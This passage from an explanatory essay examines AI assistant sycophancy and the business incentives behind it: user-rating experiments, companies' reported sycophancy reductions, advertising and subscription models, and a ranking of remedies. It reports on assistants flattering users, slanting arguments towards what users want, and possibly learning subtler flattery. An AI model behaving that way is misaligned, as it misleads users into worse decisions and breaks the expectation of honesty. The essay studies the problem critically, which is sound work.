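OpenAI then promised to treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when user tests looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and proposed an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some models early. But OpenAI didn't say who would make the final decision, or whether that person's pay could depend on user growth. The Code Orange memo, with its target for daily users, came about five months later. Even if a company strictly separated launch decisions from user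 growth, its chief executive would still be in charge of both.

### What flattery is worth to a subscriber

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a rough way to estimate how much revenue a company would lose by training sycophancy out of its assistant. They trained a small open model on preferences that 1,500 people had expressed in 2023. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and another also adapted to each person. Two years later, 530 of those people compared these versions with the original without knowing which was which.

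They rated the new versions 4.3 and 5.8 points higher than the original on a 100-point scale. Training had also raised sycophancy by 0.5 points on a 10-point scale, as scored by another AI model. With answer length and other traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher. So sycophancy can account for about 1.1 points of the improvement, or between a fifth and a quarter. More specific answers account for about twice as much, and a company could keep those while reducing sycophancy.

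Participants also said how much they would pay for each model. They bid 33 and 43 cents a week more for the trained versions than for the original. If sycophancy explains the same share of these bids as of the ratings, it is worth about 8 cents a week, or less than 2% of a $20 monthly subscription.

This estimate treats correlations as causes, relies on hypothetical bids, and doesn't account for the possibility that flattery keeps people from cancelling. Still, it suggests that most of what users value in a preference-trained model doesn't depend on flattering them.

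### Have companies reduced sycophancy?

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* lists less sycophancy among the model's main improvements over its predecessors. On messages that could provoke sycophancy, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, according to *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the launch. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The commentary welcomes the change but warns that training against obvious flattery could eventually produce flattery that is harder to notice.

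In October 2025 OpenAI updated the model again with advice from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that this cut unsatisfactory responses by 65–80%. The figure covers responses to signs of distress, so it doesn't measure sycophancy alone.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 when people asked for relationship guidance. Anthropic had added training data on such guidance, and the model also improved in other subjects. The improvement in other subjects is encouraging because a company can't write training examples for every kind of advice.

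These results seem to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that models lean towards their users about as much as they did in 2024, probably because the tests measure different things. OpenAI's fixed test uses messages that could provoke a bad answer, while Conlon and Schwardmann count arguments about ordinary decisions. Companies seem to have become better at removing obvious flattery than at removing a mild slant in the choice of arguments.

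### Asking users later

A company could also change when it asks for a rating. The woman with the bakery might give the assistant a thumbs-up on the day it praises her plan and a thumbs-down three months later, when the oven can't keep up. Training on the later rating would reward the warning about the oven.

Few people would answer such a question, though, and those who had stopped using the assistant would be the hardest to reach. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tested an easier alternative, in which raters saw simulated consequences of an assistant's advice before judging it. Assistants trained this way helped people reach their goals more often than those trained on immediate ratings, and people were more satisfied with them. The method depends on a realistic simulation, which is harder to build for a quarrel between sisters than for a purchase.

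### Does the payer gain from a true answer?

| Source of revenue | What brings in more money | Does the payer gain from a true answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Renewals | Usually, though she may also be paying for praise |
| Advertising | Clicks and sales | Only when the truth favours a purchase |
| Payment per use | More questions and longer answers | Usually, since the payer is often a business that relies on the work |
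| Purchase by an employer | Contract renewals | Yes, but the manager who uses the assistant may not |
| Purchase by a health system | Contract renewals | Yes, if it also pays for the results of bad advice |
| Public provision | A larger public budget | Usually, except when the truth embarrasses the government |

An AI company can earn more from advertising when its assistant encourages users, even if no advertiser influences the answers. If the assistant endorses the woman's plan for a bakery, she may click on an advertisement for ovens, which she would have no reason to buy if it talked her out of the plan. Training the assistant to raise advertising revenue could therefore make it more encouraging, even if it never mentioned a product.

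Charging per use creates a different bias. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' experiment preferred longer first answers, so a company that charges by the amount of text could please users and earn more by being wordy. But a business customer can notice wordiness more easily than bad advice, and can compare suppliers' bills.

A health system that pays for later treatment has a good reason to want accurate answers. Suppose an assistant wrongly reassures patients, which saves a $100 appointment each time but leads one patient in 100 to need treatment costing $20,000, an average of $200 per patient. A national health service keeps the saving but pays for all the treatment, so it loses an average of $100 per patient. A private insurer that expects 60% of the patients who will need treatment to leave before then expects to pay only $80 per patient, so it gains $20.

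A publicly funded assistant would not need to sell advertisements or retain subscribers. But like a public rating agency, it would be less reliable when judging the government that funds it. These comparisons are based on reasoning about incentives, because no study has compared the same assistant under all these arrangements.

Moving everyone to subscriptions would also be difficult. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) reports survey experiments in which free users preferred an assistant with advertisements, while paying users preferred to keep their subscriptions. OpenAI lets free users avoid advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day, which at least gives people who can't pay a choice.

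*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) offers a more optimistic argument for leaving the choice to companies. In its model, the design that earns the most revenue is also best for welfare unless another design earns nearly as much. But the model counts the company's revenue as part of welfare and limits how much users can gain or lose, so enough extra revenue outweighs any harm to users.

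### The companies' positions on advertising

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026), OpenAI promised that advertisements would not influence answers and that it would not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. It kept its more expensive subscriptions free of advertisements, but not the $8-a-month Go plan. During the initial test, it also barred advertisements near topics such as health and politics.

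OpenAI uses separate systems to select advertisements and write answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). The advertising system reads the conversation to find a suitable product. This separation should stop an advertiser from buying a more favourable answer. With this separation alone, though, OpenAI could still favour models that bring in more advertising revenue when it decides what to release, so the barrier around release decisions matters here too.

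Google shows ads above, below and, in some markets, within its search engine's AI summaries. Microsoft separates ads from Copilot's own answers, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*.

Anthropic rejects advertising altogether. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that even advertisements kept separate from the assistant's answers give a company a reason to maximise how long people stay and how often they return, when the most useful conversation may be a short one. It adds that advertising tends to spread once a company depends on it. Anthropic earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, so refusing advertisements costs it less than it would cost a company with a billion free users. Anthropic may still reconsider, and has promised only to explain its reasons if it does.

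OpenAI's first year with advertising gives that prediction some support. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company had changed its advertising rules four times since March and allowed some health and finance advertisements. This did not necessarily break a promise, because a health company can advertise without its advertisements appearing beside conversations about illness. Later that month, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that in most campaigns advertisers now paid for clicks or optimised for outcomes such as sales. The company also planned to explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach users.

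In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that ChatGPT can reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. Independent testers could check this with ordinary accounts.

Even if an AI company sells no advertising, its model may receive advertisements through the outside tools it connects to. *Ads for Agents* (2026) studies such tools, some of which place advertisements in the results they return. The model reads these advertisements before it answers, so the company would still need to filter or label them.

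### Second opinions and neutral wording

Users can ask another company's assistant, which is similar to rotating rating agencies, but this helps less than they might hope because all 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested leaned towards the user.

Suppose two assistants each wrongly approve 40% of flawed plans. If their mistakes are independent, the second will catch 60% of the flawed plans that the first approved. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.6, it will catch only 24%. The second assistant can still be useful if it raises a different objection, even when its overall verdict is also too favorable.

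Paying for more computation doesn't seem to help either. When Conlon and Schwardmann ran three models at their lowest and highest reasoning settings, the share of supporting arguments changed by only a few percentage points, in no consistent direction.

Changing the question is more promising because it removes the hint about what the user wants to hear. The woman could ask about her oven and sales target without mentioning how excited she is. *Just Ask for a Table* found that a short request can also overcome a commercial slant.

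Few people will remember to do this, so a company could do it for them. The assistant would first answer a version of the question with the user's hopes removed, then use that answer in its reply. If this doubled the cost of an answer but applied to only 5% of questions, total costs would rise by about 5%. The question would need to be rewritten carefully, because having already handed in her notice may affect which advice is useful to her.

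### Would people choose candour?

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI argued that a single default personality can't suit 500 million people. It later added a "Candid" style to ChatGPT's settings. A setting like this respects users' choices, but the people who most need candour may be the least likely to choose it. Most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment chose the sycophantic assistant.

Kirk and colleagues let participants edit the instructions they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave. Only 46.8% did, and most edits were small. But 92% agreed that the old instructions still described what they wanted, so the low editing rate doesn't prove apathy. People also rated methods that ask for their preferences as more acceptable than methods that infer them, by 74 points to 53. They seem to like having a say, but we can't tell from these figures how many would look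 for a candour setting in an ordinary app.

Some users will object that a company shouldn't override what they rate highest. That objection is reasonable when the company makes an assistant colder, because many people value feeling understood, but it is weaker when the company stops the assistant from leaving out facts. The company also can't avoid choosing, since training on thumbs-up ratings is itself a decision about which of the user's wishes should count. A reasonable default would keep the warmth, include the problem with the oven, and let users adjust the tone.

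### Ranking the measures

The ranking below gives more weight to measures that act on the answer itself, then considers how well researchers or companies have tested them.

| Rank | Measure | Directness | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Better training signals, with release tests that can block a launch | High: changes the model everyone uses | Large reductions in companies' own tests, but little change in the mild slant |
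| 2 | Neutral wording by default | High: removes the cue before the model answers | Good evidence that wording matters; little from real products |
| 3 | Later ratings | High: changes what the model learns to please | Promising experiments with simulated outcomes |
| 4 | Separating growth staff from release decisions | Medium: protects the decision, but not the training data | Rating cases show violations, not better judgements |
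| 5 | Changing who pays | Low: changes the company's motives | Mostly theory |
| 6 | Second opinions | Low: relies on the user to compare answers | Models lean the same way |
| 7 | Candour settings | Low: helps only those who choose them | Many people prefer agreement |

Ranking revenue fifth is the most debatable placement. Changing who pays would not correct any answer by itself, but it could determine whether a company keeps the first four measures when they drive users away. If the estimate from Kirk and colleagues' bids is roughly right, a subscription business could afford to keep those measures. No similar estimate exists for a business that depends on advertising, where an encouraging answer may lead directly to a sale.
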